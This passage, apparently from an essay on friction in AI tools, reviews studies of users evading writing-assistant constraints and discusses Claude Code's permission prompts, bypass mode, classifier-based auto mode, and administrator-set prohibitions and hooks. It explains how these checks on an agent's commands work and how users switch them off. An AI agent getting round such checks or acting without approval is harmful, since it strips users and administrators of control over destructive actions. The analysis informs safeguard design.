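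The delay reduced copying as much as the argument requirement did, so the reduction may have come from the wait alone. The requirement does appear to have led to more prompts and faster judging. However, the researchers recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault left 14 of its 94 members without writing help.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, found much more annoyance. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and without AI. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another asked users to draft their own answer first. A third hid the reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it unless the user kept restarting a 15-second timer. The last two limited replies, one to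 a single sentence and the other to questions.

All six versions increased people's workload, frustration and time taken, but also their sense that the writing was their own. With the ordinary chatbot, the average rating for ownership was 2 out of 5. The version that only asked questions raised it by 2.25 points. It also raised the average score for recalling the text from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1.

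Writing without AI did better still. It raised ownership by 2.71 points, produced a recall score of 0.88, and took less time on average than any of the six versions with friction. If the aim was to have people think for themselves, the simplest way for these short paragraphs was to switch the chatbot off. A version with friction has to offer something more, such as useful facts or criticism, to justify keeping the chatbot.

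Participants also worked to get around the constraints. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request. Another complained that supplying 100 words to get back 50 was "not a good trade-off". A participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting information and found the chatbot's endless questions frustrating, but the same questions helped another who was still looking for a direction.

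The two experiments may have reached different results partly because they were designed differently. Chen and Gero's participants tried every version within about an hour, so they knew how easy the ordinary chatbot was to use. Most of Su and colleagues' participants had no such comparison during the study. The friction was also milder in the essay experiment, where the assistant would discuss the subject throughout.

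Other research is inconclusive. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Friction can also fail to improve decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three interventions meant to make them think first didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy hard thinking less.

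If friction is optional, the people who need it may decline it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, describes one participant who pasted the AI's output word for word and then rejected friction outright. It recommends making friction "a nudge, not a trap". *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) adds that users should understand why the system prompts them to pause and how to continue, which would also meet part of Bye and Kuhlmann's demand for openness.

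Ratings of satisfaction or frustration don't show which version people would choose. An experiment could have each person work both with and without friction, show them how many errors they caught and how long they took each way, and then let them choose one version for a further task. If most people caught more errors with friction but still turned it off, a designer could no longer claim that they would want it if they knew the facts. If most people kept it, they wouldn't need to be forced to use it.

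### Who can switch the check off

Claude Code shows how much users' control over the rules depends on defaults and on administrators. Its bypass mode lets the agent work without approval prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 per cent of interactive sessions in usage data from around June started in this mode. It also reported that 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

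These figures suggest that many users find the prompts too burdensome, but they don't show how many are being reckless. The 25 per cent is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Some users may have been working in a sandbox where the agent could do little damage. To interpret a bypass rate, a company would need to know what the agent could reach in those sessions and why users turned the prompts off.

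The argument for bypass is that a user may know her situation better than the software does. An experienced programmer working on a disposable copy of a project gains little from approving each command. Bypass also lets her proceed when the rules are wrong. The main argument against bypass is that other people may suffer the damage. Bypass also removes useful checks along with annoying ones, so a user who turns it on to avoid approving test runs also loses the prompt before a deletion.

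A strict rule gives less protection the more often users bypass it. If users bypass permission prompts in a quarter of sessions, the share of dangerous commands stopped falls from the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's paid testers caught to about 10 per cent (0.75 × 13.6). Auto mode, which blocked 89 per cent, would still stop about 10 per cent if users bypassed it in 88 per cent of sessions. This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and that the testers behaved like ordinary users, both of which are doubtful. But it shows why a check that users tolerate can protect more than a stricter one they switch off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

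Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, and announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users who have set their own default keep it, and others who have chosen a different mode may get one prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic has also stopped charging users on the main subscription plans for the classifier's extra computation, so auto mode costs them no more than bypass.

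A default protects people who never open the settings, and those who dislike it can change it. Given the testers' results, keeping manual approval would not have been a neutral choice either. But a default also lets Anthropic decide for people who may not know they have a choice. They see fewer commands, so they have less information for judging the agent's work. Individual subscribers also had only a week between the August announcement and the change, whereas Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

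The October extension has weaker public evidence behind it. Anthropic says the data in its announcement are specifically about Claude Code. Users of its other apps may ask for different kinds of work and have less experience judging an agent's actions. The classifier could help them more than it helps programmers, or it could misread their requests more often. To find out, Anthropic would need to measure both error rates again in those apps.

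A low rate of switching away from a default doesn't prove that people like it. A company could test this by asking a random group of new users to choose a mode, with a short description of each and nothing selected in advance. Suppose 75 per cent of them chose auto mode, while 95 per cent of users who started in auto mode by default stayed in it. The 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share of users who stayed in auto mode only because it was the default.

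Claude Code users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, so they can use auto mode for routine repairs and approve each command on a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But easy switching weakens any rule that applies only in one mode, such as auto mode's hard block on sending private data outside the organisation. That block restrains the agent more than it restrains the user, which is reasonable if she is entitled to send the data.

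Administrators can set the default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. They can also add prohibitions to auto mode that users can't lift by asking the agent to go ahead. To apply a ban in other modes too, they can use a hook that users can't disable. Garner Health, a health company, has made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so they no longer depend on each person's list of permitted commands.

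Rules that administrators set centrally are easiest to justify when a mistake would harm colleagues or customers. They also still apply when a user is tired, in a hurry or following an attacker's instructions. However, when a rule blocks legitimate work, the employee loses time and the administrator who wrote it doesn't. An employee who can't get an exception may give up or switch to a personal account, where the company has no checks. The company's log would then show fewer problems than before.

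Bye and Kuhlmann's conditions suggest how to make such prohibitions fairer. When the layer blocks an action, it should show the user which rule applied, why the rule exists and who can change it. The organisation should record how many people request an exception, how long they wait and how often they succeed. If administrators grant nearly every request, the rule is probably too broad. If there are few requests, the rule may be good or users may not know how to object, so the organisation also has to test whether users can find the procedure.

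A better rule may be enough for the programmer who wants to delete her own four branches. The server records who created each branch, so the administrator could replace the ban on all deletions with a ban on deleting other people's branches, and require a named owner's consent to delete a branch that several people use.
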